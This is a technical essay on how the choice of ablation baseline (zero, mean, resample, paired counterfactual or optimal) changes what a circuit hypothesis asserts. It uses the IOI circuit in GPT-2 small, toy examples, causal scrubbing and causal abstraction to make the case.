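# How the choice of ablation baseline changes what a circuit hypothesis asserts

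## Circuit claims and how ablation tests them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Its typical product is a circuit hypothesis, the claim that a small part of a network produces one particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) gives a well-known example. It explains how GPT-2 small, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". According to the paper, some of the model's components find the names, others rule out the name that occurs twice, and a last group outputs the remaining name.

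If the three-step account is right, the model should still continue with "Mary" when a researcher leaves those components alone and replaces the output of the rest of the model. The researcher has to choose replacement values, because the intact components will compute with whatever numbers they receive. These values could be zeros, averages over many sentences, values from a sentence about different people, or constants tuned to do as little damage as possible. The three-step account does not favour any of these options. The prediction can hold for one and fail for another, and published tests of circuits do not all use the same one.

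### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between input and output, the model keeps a long vector of numbers at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer of the model then adds something to it. Two kinds of component do the adding:

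- An attention head moves information between positions. At the word "for" in the prompt above, a head can give a large weight to the earlier position of "Mary", copy part of what the stream holds there, and add it to the stream at "for".
- An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at each position into logits.

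The residual stream is a running sum, so the output of a head in the third layer is still part of the total in the tenth, and any component in between can use it. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every later component that could use its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses this representation, as does most of the literature. Removing a head changes the sum that everything downstream receives, including the components the researcher meant to leave alone.

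### Indirect object identification

In Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) task, every prompt introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the subject of a second clause. The correct continuation is the other person's name, the indirect object. The team generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and things. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

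The circuit they proposed contains 26 attention heads. In the running prompt, *duplicate token heads* at the second "John" attend back to the first and add a signal that the name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the *name mover heads* away from both occurrences of "John". The name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. The other heads have supporting roles, such as detecting the repetition by a second route or making the correct answer less likely, which may keep the model from being overconfident. Wang and colleagues also specified the positions where each head matters, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

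Testing the circuit takes a second set of sentences, which resemble the IOI prompts but have no right answer. Wang and colleagues made these by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, and called the result the ABC distribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give this pair as an illustration:

- IOI prompt: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
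- ABC prompt: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

The ABC prompt keeps the grammar, and a name is still a sensible continuation. But no name occurs twice, so there is no repeated name to rule out that would leave a single answer. Activations from ABC prompts therefore carry the form of the sentence without the information that solves the task. Ordinary IOI prompts would work less well because each one repeats a name, so even an average over thousands of them would still carry the information that a name was repeated.

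IOI is still a standard test case. Miller and colleagues describe its circuit as the most studied in any language model, and in 2026 Li and Subramani included the task in experiments on models with up to four billion parameters.

### Circuit, complement and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to produce a given behaviour. The rest of the network is the circuit's complement. Ablation replaces a component's activation (the vector it outputs) during a run so that the component no longer carries its usual information.

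The usual test ablates the whole complement at once. The researcher runs the model on a prompt $x$. Whenever the computation reaches a component outside the circuit, the researcher overwrites its activation $a_i$ with a replacement $\tilde a_i$ and lets the run continue. Miller and colleagues write this in the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention:

$$F(x) = M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_i = \tilde a_i)\ \text{for every}\ i \notin C\big)$$

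Here $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the model with everything outside $C$ ablated. The ablation baseline is the rule for choosing $\tilde a_i$.

The circuit's own components still recompute their outputs during such a run. A name mover head late in the model, for example, reads from a residual stream that now contains the contributions of earlier circuit heads plus all the replacement values. The replacements are therefore part of the circuit's input, which is why the baseline can determine the result.

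In Wang and colleagues' main tests, "everything outside the circuit" included only attention heads, and the MLP blocks were left intact. In a separate test, they knocked out every MLP block after the first, and the model came to favour the wrong name. Their evidence therefore concerns what 26 heads can do with working MLP blocks, which is a narrower claim than the three-step story suggests.

A researcher can also ablate the circuit and leave the complement intact. This tests whether the circuit is necessary for the behaviour, whereas ablating the complement tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, for example, the model's preference for the correct name shrank by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

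### Five baselines

Below, $a(x)$ is a component's activation on the tested input $x$, and $R$ is the set of reference inputs, the sentences from which a researcher takes averages or replacement activations.

**Zero ablation** replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

$$\tilde a = 0$$

Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so a zeroed component contributes nothing to the sum. Zero ablation needs no reference inputs and works on any task, but it may push the model off-distribution, into an internal state unlike any it produces on ordinary text. The method came into circuit work with early studies such as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which examined heads that continue repeated patterns.

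**Mean ablation** uses the component's average activation over the reference inputs:

$$\tilde a = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R}\,[\,a(x')\,]$$

Mean ablation came into the study of language model circuits with the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues used the ABC prompts as the reference inputs $R$ and computed a separate average for each position within each template, so that they never averaged activations at a verb in one sentence with activations at a noun in another. Every name, place and object in their templates is a single token so that the positions line up. Other researchers average over the task's own prompts, which gives a different replacement but is also called mean ablation, so a report of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies the reference inputs.

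**Resample ablation** inserts the activation that the same component has on some other input:

$$\tilde a = a(x'), \qquad x' \sim R \ \text{independently of}\ x$$

The input $x'$ is the donor. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) made this baseline common in circuit work. The method swaps activations between inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, any input in the dataset can be its donor.

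Resample ablation and mean ablation give different results, however many draws are averaged. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different replacements. If $f$ stands for everything the model computes downstream, the first gives $f(\mathbb{E}[a])$ and the second $\mathbb{E}[f(a)]$. These are equal when $f$ is linear, but in a transformer $f$ is nonlinear.

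**Paired counterfactual ablation** also takes its replacement from a donor, but the researcher builds the donor from the tested input by changing only chosen details. With $\pi$ as the rule that makes the change,

$$\tilde a = a(\pi(x))$$

For the running prompt, $\pi$ might swap John, Mary and John for three new names and keep "store" and "flowers" where they are. The replacement then still carries whatever the two sentences have in common, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this a *partial* ablation. In what the paper calls a *total* ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of $x$, as it is for the other four baselines.

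Papers define "resample ablation" differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use it for runs with a matched, altered prompt, which is the paired version. Li and Janson use it only for an independent draw. Anyone comparing two papers that both report resample ablation has to check how the donors were chosen in each.

**Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model least:

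$$\tilde a = a^*, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\,L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

$M_a$ is the model with the component held at the value $a$, $D$ is the distribution of task prompts, and $L$ measures how far the altered output lies from the original one. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent. The result is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about which names appear in a particular sentence. It does depend on the task, because it is fitted to the task's prompts and the model's original outputs on them.

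### Two scores

A faithfulness score measures how closely the model matches the intact model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The choice of score interacts with the choice of baseline. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the metric, the replacement value and the reference distribution as choices that affect results and that researchers often leave implicit. Much of the work on language model circuits uses two scores.

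The first starts from the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For IOI that means "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the wrong one. *Logit difference recovered* expresses the ablated model's difference as a percentage of the intact model's:

$$\frac{F(x)_{\text{correct}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{correct}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

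Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit when they mean-ablated the heads outside it over ABC prompts. A negative value means the ablated model ranks the wrong name above the correct one. A value above 100% counts as a mismatch because the circuit alone gives the correct name a larger lead than the whole model does.

Some researchers rescale the score so that zero has a fixed meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the formula subtracts the value that the metric takes when every node is ablated, both above and below the line:

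$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

Here $m(C,x)$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing,x)$ is the metric with everything ablated. A score of 0 now means the circuit does no better than ablating everything, and 1 means a full match. The baseline affects both the circuit's result and the zero point of the score.

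The second score, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,F(x)\big) = \sum_t p_M(t \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(t \mid x)}{p_F(t \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* to decide which connections an automatic search should keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to measure faithfulness.

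The two scores can lead to very different conclusions about the same ablation. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% on IOI prompts, so about half of its probability lies on other tokens, and the logit difference leaves out nearly all of that half. Take a prompt where the correct name has 49% and the wrong one 1.4%. If an ablation cuts both to a tenth and spreads the removed probability over the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the logit difference recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is about 0.84 (with natural logarithms), a large change. If the ablation instead cuts only the wrong name to a tenth, the KL divergence is very small, at 0.02, but the logit difference recovered is 165%.

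## What each baseline asserts, worked through on small examples

A circuit hypothesis normally includes the claim that the rest of the model does not matter for the behaviour. That claim has several readings, and the ablation baseline settles which one an experiment tests. To see them separately, split a component's activation into a constant and a part that varies from prompt to prompt:

$$a(x) = m + v(x), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R}\,[\,a(x')\,]$$

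Here $m$ is the component's average activation over the reference inputs $R$, and $v(x)$ is the difference between its activation on prompt $x$ and that average. Since $m$ is the same for every prompt, anything the component conveys about a particular sentence, such as which name occurs twice, must be in $v(x)$. But the later layers were trained with $m$ as part of their input, so they may compute badly without it.

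Now let $f(x, \tilde a)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ when a researcher sets the component to $\tilde a$. The intact model's output is $f(x, a(x))$, and the component "does not matter" if $f(x, \tilde a)$ stays close to that. The same notation covers a whole complement if $a$ lists all of its activations. Each baseline supplies a different $\tilde a$:

| Baseline | Replacement | What a pass means |
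|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The model needs neither the constant nor the variation |
| Mean | $m$ | The model does not need the variation |
| Resample | $m + v(x')$ | It does not matter which reference input the value came from |
| Paired counterfactual | $m + v(\pi(x))$ | The details that differ between the two prompts do not matter here |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | Some constant would do |

Only zero ablation tests whether the model can do without $m$. A component that outputs the same vector on every prompt carries no information about the prompt and passes the other four tests perfectly, but it can still fail under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits with activations from an altered prompt, and states that its circuit sizes imply nothing about what happens when all other activity is set to zero. This caution is justified, because one of its circuits, for a docstring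 task in the small model Gemma-3-1B, scores 0.00 under mean ablation.

Resample ablation tests the claim that a behaviour may depend on the general distribution of a component's activations, but not on anything about them that is specific to the current input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose this reading of "does not matter" in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The most literal reading is that the model makes no use of the component at all, so replacing its activation with an enormous number would change nothing. In a real network this would wreck the output, so the literal reading cannot be what people usually mean. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, because a donor's activation has all the usual properties of the component's output and no connection to the prompt. Chan and colleagues object to zeros and averages partly because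 the component may never produce such values.

A paired counterfactual is a narrower test because it covers only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. A component that represents only that the answer should be a country has the same activation on both prompts, so the swap doesn't change it.

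Similarly, if an IOI donor also repeats a name, the circuit could omit a head that only detects repetition, and the score would not fall.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models in which most weights are zero. In one of its coding tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name differs between pairs. Patching between the two prompts would therefore not test the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. The researchers found that this kind of patching made good scores much easier to get, but they judged the resulting circuits unsatisfying and validated their hypotheses with mean ablation instead.

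Optimal ablation tests only whether some constant can replace a component's activations. Li and Janson treat a loss near zero as support for the hypothesis that the component provides no relevant information, since the constant then does as well as the real activations. The constant need not be zero, the average activation, or any value the component outputs on real text.

### Example 1: a component that adds to the output

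Take a model with two components whose output is their sum, $a + b$. The hypothesis is that $b$ is the circuit and $a$ does not matter. Over the reference inputs, $a$ is 4 or 2 equally often, so $m = 3$ and $v = \pm 1$. The test prompts come from the same distribution, and the loss is the squared difference between the ablated and the intact output. Since $b$ appears in both outputs, it cancels:

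$$\big[(\tilde a + b) - (a + b)\big]^2 = (\tilde a - a)^2$$

For any constant replacement $c$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(a - c)^2] = \sigma^2 + (m - c)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $a$, in this case 1. Zero ablation sets $c = 0$ and costs $1 + 9 = 10$. Mean ablation sets $c = 3$ and costs 1. No other constant does better than the mean, because $(m - c)^2$ cannot be negative, so optimal ablation also costs 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the model is linear in the component and the loss is squared distance.

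In resample ablation the replacement has its own variation $v'$, which is independent of $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(v' - v)^2] = \mathbb{E}[v'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[v'v] + \mathbb{E}[v^2] = 2\sigma^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the two variations are independent and each averages zero, which leaves an average loss of 2. Listing the cases gives the same result, since the loss is 0 when the donor has the same value as the prompt and 4 when it has the other value, and each happens half the time.

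| Baseline | Loss when $a=4$ | Loss when $a=2$ | Average loss | General form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16 | 4 | 10 | $\sigma^2 + m^2$ |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\sigma^2$ |
| Resample | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\sigma^2$ |

Statisticians know the factor of two from work on variable importance, which measures how much a prediction depends on each input variable. One common method shuffles a variable's values across the dataset and records the rise in error, which amounts to resample ablation of an input. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that when the true relationship is a sum of functions, one per variable, the rise in squared error is twice the variance of the shuffled variable's function. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated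 Local Effects* (2025) reports an importance of $2\beta^2$ for shuffling and $\beta^2$ for a variance-based measure.

Suppose a researcher decides in advance to accept the hypothesis only if the loss is at most 1.5. The hypothesis passes under mean and optimal ablation and fails under resample and zero ablation, although only the baseline differs between these tests. Mean ablation makes the output wrong by 1 on every prompt. Resample ablation leaves half the outputs exactly right and makes the other half wrong by 2, and squaring penalises one large error more than two small ones. If the researcher used the absolute error instead, mean and resample ablation would both give a loss of 1, and the hypothesis would pass under both.

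In an additive model like this, a researcher could also reconcile the two tests by doubling the tolerance for resampling. No such conversion works for zero ablation, because $m^2$ does not depend on the variance. If $a$ were 3 on every prompt, the squared error would be 9 under zero ablation and 0 under mean or resample ablation.

The loss under a paired counterfactual depends on the pair. If the donor's activation has the same mean and variance as the tested one, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the average loss is

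$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

An independent donor has $\rho = 0$, which gives the resample loss of 2. If the change between the prompts never affects $a$, then $\rho = 1$ and the loss is 0. If the change always turns a 4 into a 2 and a 2 into a 4, then $\rho = -1$ and the loss is 4. The same component can therefore look irrelevant or twice as important as under independent resampling, depending on what the researcher altered.

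An average over donors can also hide bad individual cases. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a stricter requirement. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the intact model's for every activation that the complement can take on inputs from a stated region:

$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(\mathcal{Z}): \quad \| f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta$$

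Here $f_G$ is the intact model, $f_C(x \mid \bar C = \alpha)$ is the model with the complement $\bar C$ held at $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\bar C}(\mathcal{Z})$ is the set of complement activations that inputs in the region $\mathcal{Z}$ can produce. The condition must hold for every prompt $x$ in a chosen set. Sampling donors cannot prove that it holds, so Hadad and colleagues use software that proves bounds on a network's output. They apply it to small vision models. In Example 1, the worst donor produces a squared error of 4, so with a tolerance of 3 the hypothesis would pass on the average donor and fail on the worst one.

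### Example 2: a component whose sign is irrelevant

Now let the output be $|a| \times b$, where $a$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The intact model always outputs $b$. The hypothesis that the sign of $a$ does not matter is true, because the model discards the sign.

Resample ablation confirms the hypothesis because every donor supplies $+1$ or $-1$, both of which have absolute value 1, so the output is still $b$ and the loss is zero. Any paired counterfactual also gives zero loss. Mean ablation inserts the average of $+1$ and $-1$, which is 0, so the output becomes $0 \times b = 0$. The squared error is then $b^2$, as large as if the model had stopped working. Zero ablation also inserts 0 and gives the same error.

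Optimal ablation passes because a constant of $+1$ or $-1$ reproduces the output exactly. The search for the constant starts at the mean, which is the worst value between these two solutions, but a small step in either direction reduces the loss.

Whether zero ablation gives a wrong answer here depends on the claim being tested. The failure is correct if the claim is that one could delete the component, because the model has no output without a factor of size 1, but it is misleading if the claim is that the model uses no information from the component's sign. Mean ablation is harder to defend, because researchers usually use it to keep the constant part of a component's contribution and remove only the information. Here the constant part of the *activation* is 0, while the constant part of its *effect* is a factor of 1. The two coincide when the rest of the model is linear in the component,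 as in Example 1, but the absolute value function is not linear.

### When resampling is the stricter test

Resampling was harder to pass in Example 1 and easier in Example 2. The shape of the loss explains the difference. For a given prompt $x$, let $\ell_x(\tilde a)$ be the loss as a function of the replacement value. Mean ablation costs $\ell_x(m)$, and resample ablation costs the average of $\ell_x(a(x'))$ over donors. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, the value at the average is no greater than the average of the values:

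$$\ell_x\big(\mathbb{E}[a(x')]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_x(a(x'))\big]$$

The left side is the mean-ablation loss and the right side is the resample-ablation loss. If the inequality holds for each prompt, it also holds on average over prompts. So when the loss is convex in the replaced value, resample ablation is at least as strict as mean ablation, provided both use the same reference inputs and the donors are independent of the tested prompt. The same is true for a whole complement, whether its activations come from one donor or several, because the average replacement is the same either way.

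In Example 1 the loss $(\tilde a - a)^2$ is a parabola, which is convex, and the gap between the two sides is exactly the variance. In Example 2 the loss is

$$\ell_x(\tilde a) = b^2\,(|\tilde a| - 1)^2$$

Its graph is shaped like a W, touching zero at $-1$ and $+1$ and rising to $b^2$ at 0. The donors are at the two low points and their average is at the peak between them, so the order reverses.

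Some parts of a language model come close to the convex case. For example, an attention head in the last layer adds directly to the logits if we ignore its effect on the MLP block after it and the rescaling that the model applies before computing its logits. The KL divergence from the intact model's prediction is convex in the logits, so resampling this head gives an average KL divergence at least as high as replacing the head with its mean. The logit difference is linear in the logits, so its average over donors equals its value under mean ablation, even when the two baselines give different KL divergences.

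Li and Janson give an example in which removing a component's information and replacing it with wrong information lead to very different KL divergences. A classifier receives one of two inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and assigns probability 1 to the correct label. If the component's information is removed, a sensible model assigns each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the component instead carries the activation from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite. Suppose that the output probability changes linearly as the activation moves between its two values. Mean ablation then gives a loss of 0.69, while resample ablation gives an infinite average loss because half the resampled activations come from the wrong input.

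For components further from the output, the signal passes through many nonlinear steps, so convexity is not guaranteed. Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks separately on the IOI task and averaged the results. The mean KL divergence was 0.0405 under mean ablation and 0.0559 under resample ablation, a ratio of about 1.4, where the additive model would give 2. Under optimal ablation it was only 0.0035, less than a tenth of the value for mean ablation. In Example 1 optimal and mean ablation gave equal results, so the additive model poorly describes how GPT-2 small uses its components.

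Part of the ordering holds without convexity. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is the average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. A hypothesis that passes under zero, mean or independent resample ablation therefore also passes under optimal ablation at the same tolerance, as long as the search finds the true optimum and both tests use the same prompts and loss. A paired counterfactual is an exception because its replacement depends on the prompt and can give a lower loss than any constant, as it does in Example 1 when the pair leaves $a$ unchanged.

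### Causal scrubbing

Plain resampling tests only whether a component matters, but most circuit hypotheses also specify what it represents. The IOI account, for example, describes what the duplicate token heads signal. Causal scrubbing tests such claims by restricting the donor inputs. A component's activation may come only from an input that matches the current one on the feature the component is hypothesized to represent.

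To use the method, a researcher first has to write the hypothesis in a formal way. Chan and colleagues require three things:

- a graph $G$ of the model's actual computation
- a graph $I$ of the interpretation, in which each node is a feature that a person could compute from the input
- a correspondence $c$ that matches each node of $I$ to a node of $G$

The correspondence records which component represents which feature, but not how the activation encodes it.

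Their main example is a model that receives three numbers and has to predict a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C feed into a component D, which determines the output. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second number is greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of these is true. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. With illustrative numbers, one round of the procedure goes as follows:

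1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for the end.
2. Start from the output and work backwards. For the reference input, the feature at D is "true". Draw another input for which it is also true, say (8, 0, 4), and use that input for everything upstream of D.
3. Choose donors for the components that feed D. The donor for A has to agree with (8, 0, 4) that the first number is greater than 3, so (4, 9, 1) is allowed. The donor for B has to agree that the second number is not greater than 3, so (2, 3, 6) is allowed. For C, any input will do.
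4. Apply the same rule to the inputs of A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so compute A from the 4 in its donor and take the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B from the 3 in its donor, again with the other two numbers from a random input.
5. Compute D from the resulting activations of A, B and C, and compare the model's output with the label of the reference input.

In one round, the activations that reach D come from five different inputs, none of which is the reference input. The researcher repeats this with new draws and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should be about the same as the intact model's.

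Chan and colleagues report the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the labels, so that the model's outputs are scored against labels from other inputs. This loss is higher than that of a well-calibrated guess made with no information about the input. A scrubbed model that only outputs such a guess can therefore score above 0%.

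The backward procedure treats each path through the model separately, so it can test more than an ordinary swap can. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in a comparison of methods for testing interpretability hypotheses, explain this with a graph in which B feeds D both directly and through C. If a researcher replaces B and C in the ordinary graph, D depends on two donors at most. Causal scrubbing in effect makes a separate copy of B for each path, so D can receive B's value from one donor while C receives it from another. A correct hypothesis must also hold under these mixtures.

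The wording of the hypothesis now determines the donors. We can change Example 2 so that $a$ takes the values $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$ equally often, and $b = 1$. The hypothesis "only the size of $a$ matters" allows swaps between $2$ and $-2$ and between $1$ and $-1$, and the loss is zero. The hypothesis "$a$ does not matter" allows any swap, so half the donors have the wrong size and the average squared error is 0.5. The hypothesis "only the sign of $a$ matters" allows swaps between $1$ and $2$ and between $-1$ and $-2$, which also gives 0.5. Mean ablation inserts 0 and gives a loss of 2.5, whichever hypothesis we test.

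For IOI, two hypotheses about a head would look nearly the same in a paper's summary but allow different donor prompts. If the hypothesis is that the head signals *where* the repeated name is, any prompt with the repetition in the same place can be a donor, whatever the names are. If the hypothesis is that the head signals *which* name is repeated, a prompt that repeats "John" needs a donor that also repeats "John".

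Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method tests a weaker claim than the full hypothesis and cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. All of its swaps preserve the features in the interpretation, so it never changes the feature at A from "true" to "false" to check that the output responds as predicted. Interchange interventions, which Atticus Geiger and collaborators developed, do make such changes. They perform the same swap in the model and in the interpretation, then compare the outputs. As Jenner and colleagues point out, each method probably accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

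Causal scrubbing also compares averages over the dataset, not outputs on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In Example 1, resampling $a$ does not change the average of $a + b$, so the claim that $a$ does not matter would pass if the behaviour under study were the raw output. Researchers usually avoid this by using the loss as the behaviour. With $a + b$ as the correct label, resampling $a$ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, so the claim fails.

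The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* do not fully pass this test. In early experiments, the researchers found that one of the test's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

### Ablation as causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction formalizes these readings. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model with very many variables. A simpler model is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the simpler model's terms gives the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the simpler model.

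Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this idea to define what a circuit claim means. Their simpler model has only three variables. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $Z$ is a switch that is 1 if someone has cut the connections outside the circuit and 0 otherwise. The behaviour is a function $B$ that gives the expected output for the prompts that belong to the task. With $M$ as the intact network, the rule for the output is

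$$Y = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } Z = 0 \\ B(x) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ belongs to the task} \\ \text{undefined} & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ does not} \end{cases}$$

The circuit claim is true exactly when this three-variable model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that cutting the outside connections leaves $B$ intact on every prompt in the task. The last line of the rule explicitly limits the claim to those prompts.

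Geiger and colleagues write $g$ for the values that replace the cut connections. The translation from the network to the simpler, three-variable model turns "replace the outside connections with $g$" into "set $Z$ to 1", which doesn't mention $g$. Zeros, averages and fitted constants are different interventions on the network, but they all become $Z = 1$ in the simpler model. A researcher who reports only that the behaviour survives without the rest of the model is describing the simpler model, which doesn't include the baseline. But in Example 2, "$Z = 1$ leaves $Y = b$" is true if $g$ is $1$ or $-1$ and false if $g$ is 0.

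Constant baselines fit this definition directly. Random donors need a graded version, in which the researcher draws prompts and interventions from a distribution and averages a measure of how well the two models agree. The claim that a faithfulness score falls within a tolerance, as in Example 1, is graded in this way, and its truth depends on both the network and the distribution of donors.

Geiger and colleagues treat causal scrubbing separately because it also intervenes on the connections inside the circuit, replacing their values with those from inputs that agree on the relevant feature. It still fits the same three-variable model, because the procedure uses the detailed interpretation $I$ to help select the donor inputs but never intervenes on $I$ itself. The model has a variable for whether the rest of the network is active, but none for the features that the circuit computes. Even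 a perfect result under every baseline would therefore show only that an IOI circuit's heads are enough to produce the right name, not that they do it by finding the repeated name and ruling it out.

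## The arguments over which replacement is neutral

A neutral replacement would remove the information a component carries about the prompt and change nothing else. Any drop in the faithfulness score would then measure the effect of losing that information.

Zero is the simplest candidate, since a component that adds nothing to the residual stream seems to be absent. But Li and Subramani, who use zero ablation in their main experiments, acknowledge that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. Ordinary training does not push the later layers to treat it as neutral. Using the component's average activation instead preserves its usual contribution, but this also has problems.

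### Three objections to zeros and averages

Chan and colleagues object to both baselines on three grounds.

One argument is that replacing a component's output with zero or its average pushes the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its activations form a ring when plotted. The average is at the centre of the ring, where there are no activations, and zero could be anywhere. Training has not shaped what the model does at either point.

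Another objection to mean ablation is that its effect on the score is unpredictable. Suppose a model estimates a number, and one of its modules makes no difference on the data under study, but fixing that module at its average raises every estimate by 1. If the correct answer is 10 and the model's estimate is 12, mean ablation raises the squared error from 4 to 9. If the estimate is 8, mean ablation lowers the error from 4 to 1. The module looks useful on some prompts and harmful on others, although it is irrelevant on both. Resampling changes neither estimate, because the module's ordinary values make no difference.

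Part of this problem comes from scoring against correct answers. Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact model's output, so no ablation can appear to improve it. In this example, mean ablation would then produce a loss of 1 on every prompt. The module would still wrongly look important, but the error would at least be consistent.

The last objection is that zeros and averages remove variation that the model may rely on. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The model normally uses modules 1 and 2. When dropout switches off module 2, the model uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. If module 2's average is zero, zero and mean ablation both look like dropout, so the model switches to module 3 and module 2 seems irrelevant. Resampling gives module 2 an active but wrong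 value, so the model doesn't switch to module 3 and performance falls.

In this example, the model *uses* module 2 but doesn't *need* it. Zero ablation correctly measures whether the model needs the module. Li and Janson regard dropout as the one setting where zero ablation accurately measures missing information, because the model has learned in training that zero means "no information". They don't recommend training with dropout to make models easier to interpret, since it encourages several components to do the same job, which makes behaviour harder to localise.

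None of this has settled the matter in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* lists the same three objections and still defends mean ablation.

### Why a donor is not neutral either

A donor's activation carries information about the donor's prompt. If a name mover head receives its activation from a prompt whose answer is "Anna", the head stops promoting the correct answer, "Mary", and starts promoting "Anna". KL divergence captures both changes, but the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" mostly leaves out the shift toward "Anna".

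Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the baselines on a common scale. They take a prompt $x$ and a partner $x'$ with the opposite answer, and describe any replacement value $v$ by its position relative to the two natural activations:

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x), \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

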